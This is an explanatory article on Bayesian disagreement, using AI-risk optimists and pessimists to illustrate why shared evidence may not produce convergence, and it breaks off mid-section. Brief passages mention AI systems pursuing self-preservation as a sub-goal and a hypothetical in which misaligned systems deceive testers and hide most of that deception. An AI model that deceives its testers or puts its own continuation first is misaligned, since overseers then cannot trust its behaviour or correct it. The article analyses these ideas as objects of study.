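# Disagreement over likelihoods and why evidence does not bring AI risk optimists and pessimists together

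## How evidence is supposed to bring two people to agree

Researchers, forecasters and company heads who work on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how likely it is to cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, a probability informally called p(doom). *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects estimates that run from 0% (Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy). LeCun and Hinton both hold the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, so skill at building AI does not by itself determine a person's estimate. In this dispute, pessimists give the catastrophe a substantial probability and optimists give it a low one. Many on both sides expect events to persuade the other. Bayesian reasoning, the standard mathematical account of how evidence should change beliefs, supports that hope only if the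 two sides agree on how probable each finding would be if each view were true, a condition that people rarely state.

Optimists reach their low figure in two ways. Capability sceptics reach it because they think that AI will not become very powerful soon. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) reports that many of them think enlarging today's systems will not produce artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine that matches people across most intellectual work) without scientific breakthroughs whose timing nobody can predict. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, and 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Only a tenth of the people he wrote to replied, and the answers are now old for this field. Capability sceptics reject the outlook that Williams (2026)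 describes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, in which AI soon automates AI research, far surpasses human ability, and transforms the world shortly afterwards. Williams thinks it would be wrong to dismiss that outlook as the talk of charlatans.

Other optimists expect powerful AI and think people will manage it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that engineers can make AI safe the way they made cars and planes safe, by releasing versions, watching what goes wrong and fixing it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative but expect its effects to come slowly because people and organisations change slowly, and they want society's resilience to become a central defence. Two of them had earlier taken a related position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's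 *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. Amadori and colleagues note that some people in this camp agree with the pessimists about nearly everything except the outcome. They too expect machines that could outmanoeuvre any human attempt at control, but they trust that someone will find a reliable method of control in time.

The two routes can be hard to tell apart in a single person. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023, the median optimist put a 90% probability on AI exceeding human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median pessimist put it at 88%. The optimists' low risk estimates therefore seldom came from a belief that such AI would not arrive this century, though an optimist could give this forecast and still think such AI is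 not close.

### Odds, likelihoods and Bayes factors

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 25% means odds of 1 to 3. Someone who learns a piece of evidence E that bears on a hypothesis H should change the odds like this:

posterior odds of H = [P(E if H is true) ÷ P(E if H is false)] × prior odds of H

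The prior is the probability a person gives to H before seeing E, and the posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. The two terms in the brackets are likelihoods. A likelihood is the probability of E if a given hypothesis is true. The ratio of the two likelihoods is the Bayes factor.

Suppose one patient in a hundred has a disease, and a test for it comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 9% of the healthy. The Bayes factor of a positive result is 90 ÷ 9, or 10, so the prior odds of 1 to 99 become 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. The patient is still probably well, but the result is useful because it multiplied the odds by ten. Evidence is diagnostic when its Bayes factor is far from 1, in either direction. If the test also came back positive for 90% of the healthy, a doctor would still expect a positive result from a sick patient but would learn nothing from it. The Bayes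 factor would be 1, which leaves the odds unchanged, as the University of Dundee's *Updating odds* shows by putting that number into the rule.

James Hawthorne writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* that likelihood ratios "carry the full import of the evidence", so evidence affects the comparison between hypotheses only through them. He adds that if findings are independent of one another given a hypothesis, their Bayes factors multiply.

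### Where two doctors can part company

Two doctors who disagree about the patient with the positive test may hold different priors. One may work where 1 patient in 100 has the disease and arrive at 9%, while the other works where 1 in 5 has it, starts from odds of 1 to 4, and arrives at 71%. They may also have different evidence, for example if only one of them has seen a scan. Or they may assign different likelihoods to the same test result. If one doctor believes that the laboratory contaminates its samples, so that healthy patients test positive as often as sick ones, then the result that multiplied her colleague's odds by 10 should not change hers.

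These disagreements need different remedies. Showing the scan to both doctors removes a difference in evidence. More testing resolves a difference in priors, provided the tests are good and their results keep pointing the same way. Neither remedy resolves a difference in likelihoods, since the doctor who distrusts the laboratory will distrust the next ten results as much as the first. Statisticians tend to assume that people agree on the likelihoods. Navarro and Foxcroft, in their statistics textbook, recommend that researchers publish the Bayes factor and leave readers to multiply it by their own prior odds. This is sensible when readers differ only in their priors.

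According to the philosopher James Joyce's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people with different priors can agree on likelihoods if they know the objective probability of the evidence under the hypothesis, how often such evidence turns up when the hypothesis is true, or that the hypothesis logically entails the evidence. Scientists often design experiments so that they know one of these things. For example, a laboratory can learn how its test behaves by running it on patients whose condition other methods have already established.

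Outside such settings, two people may read the same page and take in different evidence. The physicist E. T. Jaynes discussed this in a passage of *Probability Theory* (2003) that the blog post *Converging and diverging views* (2009) reproduces. He asked whether a believer and a doubter who receive the same data must move closer in opinion, and found no general theorem that they must. He explained that people seldom observe the event itself. They learn that somebody has claimed it happened, and the weight they give the claim depends on how far they trust the claimant. Scientists converge quickly, he thought, because they have good reason to trust one another's experimental reports, whereas in politics everyone suspects everyone. A reader objected beneath the post that even a dishonest opponent is slightly more likely to assert something if it is true, so hearing it should never lower one's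 belief. The objection rightly compares how likely the opponent is to make the claim if it is true and if it is false. Distrust alone brings the Bayes factor down towards 1, and it falls below 1 only if the listener thinks the opponent more likely to make the claim if it is false.

It is unclear how much of the AI dispute comes from unequal evidence. Field found that the least worried experts were also the least familiar with the ideas behind the worry. Of his respondents, 63% had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Reading about these ideas might therefore close much of the gap, but his result is a correlation. Most of the safety researchers in his sample also came through a single fellowship, so concern and familiarity may both be traits of people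 who had chosen to work on the subject. The Forecasting Research Institute came closer to testing whether reading helps. Its optimists and pessimists spent eight weeks reading background material and arguing, and learned to summarise each other's arguments well, yet they barely converged. Disagreement between people that well informed must come mainly from priors or likelihoods.

### Ten findings

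Those two groups began with median probabilities of 25% and 0.1% for an existential catastrophe by 2100. A pessimist who starts at the first figure and an optimist who starts at the second might both see ten independent findings, and agree that each is three times as probable if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Together, the findings would multiply each person's odds by 3^10, or 59,049. The pessimist's odds would rise from 1:3 to 19,683:1, a probability of about 99.99%. The optimist's would rise from 1:999 to about 59:1, or 98.3%.

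The table follows the pessimist, who uses a factor of 3 throughout, beside three versions of the optimist.

| Findings seen | Pessimist (factor 3) | Optimist, factor 3 | Optimist, factor 1 | Optimist, factor 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 75% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.011% |
| 4 | 96.4% | 7.5% | 0.1% | 0.0012% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 42.2% | 0.1% | 0.00014% |
| 8 | 99.95% | 86.8% | 0.1% | 0.000015% |
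| 10 | 99.99% | 98.3% | 0.1% | 0.0000017% |

The optimist who shares the factor of 3 multiplies the odds by the same number as the pessimist after each finding, so the pessimist's odds stay 333 times the optimist's throughout. The two end up agreeing only because both approach certainty, where large differences in odds become small differences in percentage. Even then, the pessimist gives about one chance in 20,000 that all will be well, while the optimist gives one in 60.

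The two people's estimates also move further apart before they converge. After four findings the gap has widened from 25 percentage points to 89, because the pessimist's estimate has risen quickly while the optimist's is only starting to rise. Anyone who compared the estimates at that stage would conclude that evidence was driving the two people apart, although they agreed about what every finding meant. Agreement also requires the findings to keep supporting the same conclusion. Five with a factor of 3 and five with a factor of one third would cancel out and return both people to their starting estimates.

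An optimist who uses a factor of 1 accepts that all ten findings occurred but thinks each was equally probable whether or not a catastrophe is coming, so their probability stays at 0.1%. An optimist who uses a factor of one third takes the same findings as reassurance. This optimist and the pessimist both apply Bayes' rule correctly, yet the optimist's probability falls to about one in 59 million while the pessimist's climbs to near certainty. An eleventh finding of the same kind would move them further apart.

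### Why AI is a harder case

The example assumes a supply of clean, independent findings that the AI debate lacks. To get from 0.1% to even the pessimist's starting point of 25%, the optimist needs a combined Bayes factor of 333, or between five and six agreed findings with a factor of 3 each. Ten tests of one model would not count as ten independent findings, because whatever distorted the first result could distort the rest. Mathematicians have proved that opinions converge under certain conditions, but their theorems concern an endless stream of evidence, and the people in this dispute have a few years of it, which they must project a long way forward. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much trust the side that proves right about AI in 2030 should gain for its estimate of the risk by 2100.

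There is no obvious way to set the likelihoods either. A laboratory can count how often sick patients test positive, but there are no past AI catastrophes in which to count how often a given result came first. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the threat being unprecedented, which leaves estimates to rest on theoretical argument and expert judgement.

The optimists' hypothesis, "no catastrophe", covers both a world in which AI stalls and a world in which very powerful AI stays under control. The same finding can have quite different probabilities in these two worlds, so its likelihood under "no catastrophe" is an average of the two, weighted by how plausible each world seems to the person calculating it. Hawthorne warns of a similar problem with any hypothesis that amounts to "none of the above", because its likelihoods almost never have values that anyone can calculate.

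An AI catastrophe may happen once or never, so estimates of its probability cannot be tested over repeated trials as weather forecasts can. Suppose a pessimist puts the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 at 25% and an optimist puts it at 0.1%. If none happens by then, the Bayes factor in the optimist's favour is only 1.33, because the pessimist gave that outcome a probability of 75% and the optimist gave it 99.9%. If two weather forecasters gave the same 25% and 0.1% chances of rain on each of twenty separate days, and all twenty stayed dry, the factor would be about 300. A catastrophe would favour the pessimist by a factor of 250, but there might be nobody left to learn from it.

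Optimists and pessimists also disagree about whether AI offers only one trial. In a passage from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that engineers can test their ideas only while AI is too weak to kill everyone. Once it is strong enough, the ideas have to work "on the first try". Barnett and colleagues reply that AI will go through a long middle stage when it can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and that people can watch for problems and correct them during this stage. If they are right, each new system is another trial, and its good behaviour is some evidence about its successors. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, good behaviour in weak systems reveals little about strong ones, and its Bayes factor stays close to 1 however often people observe it.

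## Theorems on when Bayesian observers end up agreeing

When the optimist and the pessimist used the same factor of 3 for every finding, ten findings brought both close to certainty. Statisticians have proved general theorems of this kind, which matter to Bayesians because a prior can look like mere opinion. Edwards, Lindman and Savage wrote in 1963 that the approximate merging of initially different opinions is one reason why people call empirical research objective. Nielsen and Stewart quote this remark in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* as an example of the confidence in shared evidence that they attack. The argument is about the theorems' conditions, some of which are easy to overlook, and not about the proofs, which nobody disputes.

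### Savage's result

*Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) considers a person who has a list of hypotheses, exactly one of them true, and is about to make a long series of observations. Under each hypothesis, the observations are independent and each possible value has a fixed probability, which the person knows. Savage proved that the person is almost certain to end up giving the true hypothesis a probability close to 1, provided that its prior was not zero and that no other hypothesis gives the observations exactly the same probabilities.

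A coin that lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time illustrates the proof. Each head multiplies the odds of the 60% hypothesis by 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. If that hypothesis is true, 100 tosses will give roughly 60 heads and 40 tails. The tails cancel 40 of the heads, and the remaining 20 give a Bayes factor of 1.5^20, or about 3,300. Someone who first gave the hypothesis a 25% probability would now be at 99.9%, and someone who started at 0.1% would be at 77%. Another hundred tosses like these would put both above 99.9%. Savage's general proof takes the logarithm of the Bayes factor, which turns the product into a sum. He shows that each observation adds a positive amount on average if the true hypothesis and its rival give the observations different probabilities. By the law of large numbers, the sum then grows without limit.

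Savage was writing about one learner. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, point out that two people who see the same observations will come to agree because both converge on the truth. They add that such results assume people know how probable each signal is in each state of the world, and that even slight uncertainty about these probabilities can prevent people from ever agreeing. The two people watching the coin could start from any priors above zero, but both had to know the figures of 60% and 40%.

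### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem that needs neither a list of hypotheses nor independent observations. It concerns two people who watch the same endless sequence of observations and who each have a probability for everything the sequence might do. Call one person's probabilities P and the other's Q. The theorem has two conditions:

- P and Q are countably additive. If infinitely many events, which one could number 1, 2, 3 and so on, exclude one another, the probability that one of them happens equals the sum of their separate probabilities.
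- Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P. Every event that has probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q.

After n observations, each person updates by Bayes' rule and forecasts the rest of the sequence. Let d_n be the largest gap between their probabilities for any event, including events that depend on the whole infinite future. By the theorem, d_n goes to zero with probability 1 under Q. If P is also absolutely continuous with respect to Q, the two people agree on which events have probability zero, and both assign probability 1 to their forecasts merging.

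The proof follows the ratio of the probabilities that Q and P gave to the observations so far. Call the ratio Z_n. Someone who believes P always expects the next observation to leave it, on average, where it is. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale, and one that cannot go below zero must eventually settle at some limit Z. Absolute continuity ensures that someone who believes Q also expects it to settle, at a finite value above zero. Each new observation multiplies the ratio by the probability that Q had just given it, divided by the probability that P had given it. Once the ratio has almost stopped moving, the two forecasts must be almost the same. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture with worked simulations, gives the exact relation:

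d_n = (average of |Z − Z_n| according to P, given the first n observations) ÷ 2Z_n

The top of the fraction goes to zero and the bottom does not.

Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, prove the theorem with an argument about betting. While two people's forecasts differ, they can make bets that each expects to win. If the forecasts never converged, they could keep betting forever, and each would be certain of a net gain. One person would then give probability 1 to an event that the other gave probability 0, which absolute continuity forbids.

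In QuantEcon's main illustration, two people, here called Ruth and Omar, disagree about a coin. Ruth gives heads on the first toss a probability of 11% and Omar gives it 89%. After n tosses with k heads, their priors imply a probability of heads on the next toss of (1 + k) ÷ (9 + n) for Ruth and (8 + k) ÷ (9 + n) for Omar. QuantEcon simulated 600 tosses of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, and 386 came up heads. Ruth's forecast for the next toss was then 63.5% and Omar's was 64.7%. Over the same run d_n fell from 0.99 to 0.23, much more slowly than the gap between their forecasts, because d_n also covers statements about the endless future on which they still differed.

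Ruth and Omar come to agree about tosses, but they need not agree about why the coin behaves that way. Suppose Ruth thinks somebody bent the coin, Omar thinks the thrower has a trick, and both explanations give every sequence of tosses the same probability. Their forecasts can merge completely while Ruth's probability that the coin is bent stays at 90% and Omar's stays at 10%. The theorem covers only events that the endless sequence of tosses would determine, and no number of tosses can show which explanation is right. Savage excluded such cases from his own theorem as a "banal" exception.

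The exception is serious outside the coin example. Acemoglu and colleagues observe that an economist judging a policy wants to know its effects, and that predicting other researchers' estimates of similar policies does not answer that question. Similarly, two people could make identical forecasts of next year's AI test scores and still disagree about whether anyone will be able to control the systems tested.

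### What happens without the conditions

QuantEcon also considers two people who are certain of different things about a coin, one that it lands heads 30% of the time and the other that it does so 75% of the time. Because each rules out every alternative, no sequence of tosses changes their beliefs. Their forecasts for the next toss stay 45 percentage points apart, and d_n stays at its maximum of 1. Savage made the general point that if a person regards an event as virtually impossible, "no evidence whatsoever can lend it credibility".

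Avoiding zero probabilities is easy when there are few hypotheses but hard when there are many. Acemoglu and colleagues describe an example by the statistician David Freedman in which each observation can take infinitely many values. A person gives positive probability to possibilities arbitrarily close to the truth, but zero to the truth itself, and ends up making very different predictions from someone who knows the truth. In 1986, Persi Diaconis and Freedman found a failure in the more ordinary problem of estimating a central value from noisy measurements when the shape of the noise is also unknown. QuantEcon reports that the estimate can fail to settle on the right value even though the prior gave some probability to every region around it.

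Some zero probabilities are unavoidable. Any particular endless sequence of fair coin tosses has probability zero, yet one such sequence will occur. Because nobody has explained whose zeros a person ought to share, Nielsen and Stewart deny that rationality requires absolute continuity. The philosopher John Earman, in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), considered the idea that shared zeros help to define a scientific community. If so, the theorem might explain why members of one community converge, but it would give no reason to expect two communities to converge.

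Savage's axioms for rational choice do not require countable additivity. They permit, for example, a lottery over the whole numbers in which every number has probability zero and yet some number must win. In *Merging and Testing Opinions*, Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014) show that people with probabilities that are not countably additive can satisfy absolute continuity and never merge. They take two opinions that give the same probability to every finite run of observations and differ only about the infinite sequence as a whole. A person who holds a mixture of the two has an opinion compatible with both, but never moves towards either because no finite run of data favours one over the other.

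Pomatto and colleagues connect this failure to the problem of exposing bluffers. If experts may announce any opinion that Savage's axioms allow, an ignorant expert who suitably randomizes the announcements can probably pass any test that honest experts expect to pass. A tester who accepts only opinions for which the Blackwell–Dubins conclusion holds can design a test that honest experts expect to pass but bluffers may fail.

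Even when both conditions hold, the theorem puts no limit on how long merging takes. QuantEcon simulated 80 coins, with biases drawn from Ruth's prior. d_n was below 0.30 for 14% of the coins after 500 tosses and for 68% after 2,000. In this model the gap eventually shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tosses, so halving it takes four times as many tosses. Disagreement can also grow before it shrinks. In a small example with five possible outcomes, d_n starts at 0.20, and both observers expect the first observation to increase it, one to 0.23 and the other to 0.30. The second observation then reduces it to zero.

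In Savage's setting, the amount of evidence people need before they agree depends on how far apart the likelihoods are. Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and someone gives the true figure, 60%, a prior probability of 0.1%. They need about 85 typical tosses to reach even odds. If the two figures are 51% and 49%, they need about 8,600. For any amount of data, some prior above zero is low enough to leave a person unconvinced.

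Earman also complained, in a line that Nielsen and Stewart quote, that the phrase "almost surely" sometimes serves as "a rug under which some unpleasant facts are swept". The phrase means "with probability 1", where the probability is the observer's own. Savage's learner and the two people in the Blackwell–Dubins theorem are therefore sure that they will converge, but this does not guarantee that they will. Belot (2013) considers a Bayesian who sees a string of binary digits one at a time and judges whether it encodes a rational number. He shows that, for any such Bayesian, infinitely many strings would prevent convergence to the truth, although the Bayesian gives all of them together a probability of zero.

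### When shared evidence drives people apart

Nielsen and Stewart begin their own critique with cases in which observers receive only a little evidence. Two polling experts forecast an election in which candidates 1 and 2 compete for one party's nomination and candidates 3 and 4 for the other's. Both experts then learn that candidates 1 and 3 have won their primaries.

| Chance of winning the election | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 | Candidate 1 or 2 (first party) |
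|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A, before | 17% | 25% | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Expert B, before | 50% | 8% | 25% | 17% | 58% |
| Expert A, after | 33% | 0% | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Expert B, after | 67% | 0% | 33% | 0% | 67% |

Expert A concludes that the first party has chosen its weaker candidate, while expert B concludes that it has chosen its stronger one. The same news has a Bayes factor of 0.7 for A and 1.43 for B, so the gap between their probabilities grows from 17 percentage points to 33. Nielsen and Stewart prove that evidence moves two people's probabilities apart in this way exactly when its Bayes factor is below 1 for the person with the lower probability and above 1 for the person with the higher one.

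Both experts have read the news correctly, but they disagree about how strong each candidate is. Because "the first party wins" covers two candidates, a disagreement about how much weight each deserves becomes a disagreement about likelihoods. "No catastrophe" also covers different futures, so optimists and pessimists can diverge in the same way.

*Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) describes models in which people agree on how reliable the evidence is and on how their beliefs depend on one another, and differ only in their priors. Shared evidence can bring their beliefs as a whole closer together while their probabilities for one prominent claim move apart. The paper's real-world example is the testimony of Christine Blasey Ford and Brett Kavanaugh to a US Senate committee in 2018. The share of Americans who told pollsters they were unsure whom to believe fell from 42%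 to 22% within days, with 73% of Democrats believing Ford and 74% of Republicans believing Kavanaugh. Partisan bias could produce the same figures, so the polls cannot establish that viewers were reasoning as Bayesians.

Unlimited evidence does not always produce agreement either. Nielsen and Stewart let absolute continuity hold to a degree δ between 0 and 1. They split one person's probabilities into a part with weight δ that is absolutely continuous with respect to the other person's, and a part with weight 1 − δ that assigns probability 1 to an event to which the other person assigns probability 0. If the evidence would eventually settle every event in question, and the other person could learn from any finite run of it, the first person must give probability δ to merging and 1 − δ to complete polarisation, in which d_n rises to 1. This leaves no probability for a lasting moderate disagreement.

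One of QuantEcon's exercises fits this law with δ equal to one half. Suppose Omar now thinks every bias of the coin from 0 to 100% heads is equally likely, while Ruth thinks every bias from 0 to 50% is equally likely and rules out anything higher. Ruth is certain that their opinions will merge. But Omar thinks there is a 50% chance that the coin favours heads, in which case Ruth will never accept that it does and the two will end in total disagreement.

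### Aumann's agreement theorem

People sometimes also cite a theorem that Robert Aumann published in 1976 as a reason to expect agreement. Unlike Blackwell and Dubins, who consider people with different priors who see the same evidence, Aumann considers two people with the same prior who have seen different evidence. He proved that if their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, the posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's posterior, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

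Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives a short proof. In every situation compatible with what is common knowledge between the two people, the first person assigns the event the same probability, so the average over all those situations is that probability too. The same holds for the second person. Since they share a prior, they are averaging the same thing, so their probabilities must be equal.

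Knowing each other's probabilities is not enough to make two people agree. In one of Liang's examples, the state of the world is 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely, and two people estimate the probability that it is 1 or 4. The true state is 2. The first person knows only that it is 1 or 2 and answers 1/2, while the second knows only that it is not 4 and answers 1/3. Each can work out the other's answer, but the second cannot tell whether the first has done so. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that if people with a common prior keep announcing their probabilities to each other, they reach the same figure after a finite number of rounds. They can still agree on a poor estimate. In a case Liang gives, both people settle at 1/2, although pooling what they knew would have made them certain.

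Aumann's theorem applies only to people who share a prior, and it does not involve them learning anything new from the world. The lack of convergence in the Forecasting Research Institute's study would contradict the theorem only if the optimists and pessimists had started with a common prior, and there is no reason to think they did.

### One event and a few years of evidence

An optimist who puts the risk from AI at 0.1% and a pessimist who puts it at 25% both satisfy the condition about zeros. If LeCun means his estimate of 0% literally, it fails the condition, and no warning could ever raise it. People also keep proposing AI scenarios that nobody had listed when the argument began, and a scenario missing from the list has no prior. Sterkenburg and de Heide examined a proposal for Bayesians who add hypotheses as they learn, and found that it loses the usual guarantee of merging with the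 true hypothesis. Their own version keeps a form of the guarantee.

Countable additivity causes no trouble, because a dispute about a few outcomes by a fixed date never requires an infinite sum. Sharing evidence is difficult but possible, at least for people willing to spend weeks reading the same material.

The evidence must also eventually settle the question. For a catastrophe by 2100 it will, because any surviving observers will then agree on whether it happened. Until then, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem allows a gap of any size between the observers' probabilities. *Convergence of opinions* (Vovk, 2023) proves a related result in which either the forecasts converge or at least one forecaster is eventually discredited. However, Vovk's forecasters issue new probabilities for the infinite future at every step, so there are always more outcomes to check them against, which is not true of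 a forecast about a single event.

Savage's condition on likelihoods is the hardest to meet. He assumed a learner who knows the exact probability of every observation under every hypothesis, but optimists and pessimists have to judge for themselves how probable each test score or accident would be under each one. Evidence will bring them together only if their Bayes factors at least favor the same hypothesis.

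## How observers who read signals differently can disagree for ever

Unlike Savage's learner, people who argue about a real question usually have to work out what the evidence means from the evidence itself. In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, two such people can give very different answers to the question they care about, even though both reason perfectly, see the same endless evidence and make the same forecasts.

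### Learning what a signal means

In the model, the world is in one of two states, A or B, which nobody can observe directly. Two observers see the same public series of signals, each either a or b. Within each state, a-signals occur independently at a fixed rate, but neither observer knows the rate. Each observer therefore has a prior over the two states and, for each state, a probability distribution over the possible rates of a-signals.

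A density curve describes such a spread over all rates from 0 to 100%. The area under the curve between any two rates is the probability that the rate lies between them. Someone with no idea of the rate has a flat curve with a height of 1. If an observer's curve has a height of 2 near some rate, the observer considers rates near it twice as probable as they would be under the flat curve.

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that no curve ever touches zero, so each observer regards every rate as possible in either state. Over a long series, the share of a-signals settles at some long-run frequency r. Each observer's odds then settle too:

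final odds of A = [height of the curve for A at r ÷ height of the curve for B at r] × prior odds of A

If an observer sees n signals, k of them a-signals, and the rate of a-signals is p, the series has probability p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). The observer does not know p, so the likelihood under A is the average of this expression over all rates, weighted by the curve for A. The likelihood under B is the same average weighted by the curve for B. As n grows, the expression becomes a narrow peak around k/n, and other rates contribute almost nothing. The peak is the same in both averages, so it cancels when one is divided by the other, leaving the ratio of the two curves' heights at k/n.

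For a coin with known rates of 60% and 40%, the Bayes factor grows without limit with more tosses. In this model it settles at a fixed number, so the prior always matters. With more signals, the observers can estimate r more exactly but learn nothing further about the state. This is the identification problem, because the same long-run evidence could arise under either hypothesis. The model satisfies the conditions of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, so the observers do come to agree about future signals.

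More of the same evidence can weaken a conclusion, because the observers are learning about the signals as well as the state. Radioactive residue at one site in a country is strong evidence of a secret weapons programme, and residue at three sites looks conclusive. But if inspectors find residue everywhere they look, they will suspect their instruments or the local geology before they conclude that there is a nuclear facility at every site. In *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, an earlier version of the work, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006) presume that experts who believed Iraq had weapons of mass destruction regarded contrary reports from inspectors and journalists as biased.

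### Deception in 10% of tests

Suppose two researchers, Ines and Karl, both start out 50% confident that misalignment is the default, meaning that AI systems usually end up with goals their developers did not intend unless someone takes special care. They watch an endless series of tests, and the systems deceive their testers in 10% of them.

Ines thinks that if misalignment were the default, the rate of deception would be far above 10%. If it were not, she would expect occasional lapses to produce a rate of about 10%. Karl would expect a low visible rate from misaligned systems because he thinks they would hide most of their deception. He has no firm view of how often other systems would deceive.

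| | Density at 10% if misalignment is the default | Density at 10% if it is not | Bayes factor | Final probability that it is the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.05 | about 5% |
| Karl | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 60% |

Ines and Karl now both give deception a 10% chance in the next test, and they make the same forecasts for the next thousand, so they have no test result to bet on against each other. Another million tests with the same rate would leave Ines at 5% and Karl at 60%, because they disagree about the two curves, and the tests only establish which point on each curve applies. Changing either estimate would take separate evidence about the curves, such as how often misaligned systems conceal what they do.

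### How a small doubt can leave a large disagreement

Ines and Karl had very different curves, but Acemoglu and colleagues show that two observers can expect to disagree for ever even when they are almost sure of the rates and almost agree on them. As an observer's doubt about the rates shrinks towards nothing, that observer becomes almost certain of learning the true state. But whatever rates the two observers have in mind, there is a way of adding a vanishingly small doubt that leaves both almost certain they will disagree substantially for ever.

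Suppose Ines and Karl face a different problem. Ines is 99.9% sure that a-signals make up about 76% of signals in state A and 24% in state B, give or take half a percentage point. Karl is just as sure that the figures are 74% and 26%, with the same margin. Each assigns the remaining 0.1% to the possibility that the signals are uninformative, with every rate of a-signals equally probable in both states. Ines starts with a probability of 67% for A, and Karl starts with 33%.

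If the long-run frequency is 76%, Ines's Bayes factor in favour of A is about 100,000, and she is practically certain of A. For Karl, 76% lies outside both of the ranges he expected. Only the possibility he gave a 0.1% chance can explain it, and in that case the signals are uninformative, so he returns to his prior of 33%. At 74%, Karl would be practically certain of A and Ines would return to her prior.

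Before the first signal arrives, Ines is therefore 99.9% sure that she will learn the truth and equally sure that Karl will not. Karl is just as sure of the reverse. Each expects the gap between them to grow eventually from 33 percentage points to about 56 on average. Learning requires only that an observer trust their own account of the signals, but agreement also requires each observer to be confident that the signals will convince the other. A tiny difference in what they expect can remove that confidence.

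This expectation can change what people do. Suppose Karl owns an asset that will pay $1 if A is true, and Ines can make him a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If both knew the rates exactly, the signals would soon bring Karl's price into line with hers, so Ines would buy at once for 33 cents and expect to gain 33 cents. With the small doubt about the rates, she waits, because she expects to learn whether A is true while Karl still values the asset at 33 cents. This raises her expected gain to 44 cents.

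Ines and Karl would also seem to converge for a long time. Suppose that 76% of the signals are a-signals at every stage. After 1,000 signals, both give A a probability above 99.9%, because a 76% share would not be unusual in a sample of that size even if the true rate were close to 74%. Karl's probability falls to about 93% after 10,000 signals and to near 50% after 15,000. After 20,000 it is back at 34%, because chance no longer plausibly explains the extra two points. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that such close agreement can last arbitrarily long if the initial doubt is small enough. Two people whose estimates have been converging for years may therefore still diverge again.

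In the example, Karl dismisses the signals when their frequency surprises him, but disagreement can last without this. Even if a higher share of a-signals never counts against A, an arbitrarily small doubt can leave a real chance of permanent disagreement, though the observers may no longer be almost certain that they will disagree.

### Thin tails and fat tails

Only some small doubts have these effects. In a large class of cases, the outcome depends on the tails of the density curves, meaning how quickly the curves fall away from the rate the observer thinks most likely.

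Suppose Ines expects a signal to appear about 80% of the time in state A and 20% in state B, while Karl expects about 60% and 40%. Both initially give A a 50% probability, and the signal's long-run frequency turns out to be 80%. Ines becomes nearly certain of A. For Karl, the result is 20 points above what he expected in A and 40 points above what he expected in B, so it surprises him either way. His conclusion depends on how much less likely he considers a 40-point miss than a 20-point miss.

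If Karl's curves are bell curves (normal distributions) with a standard deviation of 10 points, the smaller miss is about 400 times as probable as the larger one, and he ends at 99.8%. If he is surer of his rates and the standard deviation is 5 points, the smaller miss is tens of billions of times as probable. Because the tails of a bell curve fall exponentially or faster, even a surprising frequency becomes stronger evidence as observers grow more confident in their rates, and they come closer to agreement as their doubt about the rates approaches zero.

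Polynomial tails fall more slowly. If the height of Karl's curve falls with the square of the distance, a miss twice as large is a quarter as probable. This remains true in the tails however narrow the curve is. As his doubt shrinks, his final probability for A approaches 80%, while Ines's approaches 100%. The gap between their final probabilities depends on how different their expected rates are. It would be about one percentage point if Ines expected 75% in state A and Karl expected 70%.

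Fat tails of this kind can arise in ordinary cases. For example, a person who would use a bell curve but does not know its variance may end up with a t-distribution, which has polynomial tails. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that people will agree if they are sure of the general form of their model, because they use the data to learn about the state. If they also doubt the model, they use the same data to revise it, so they may disagree permanently.

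### One finding, two directions

In the 10% case, it took an endless series of tests to push Ines down and Karl up. A single finding can also move people in opposite directions, even if they agree about how everything in the situation works. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) describes two doctors who see the same high cholesterol result and become more confident in opposite diagnoses. The patient has either disease 1 or disease 2, and which one the result points to depends on the patient's blood sugar, which neither doctor has measured.

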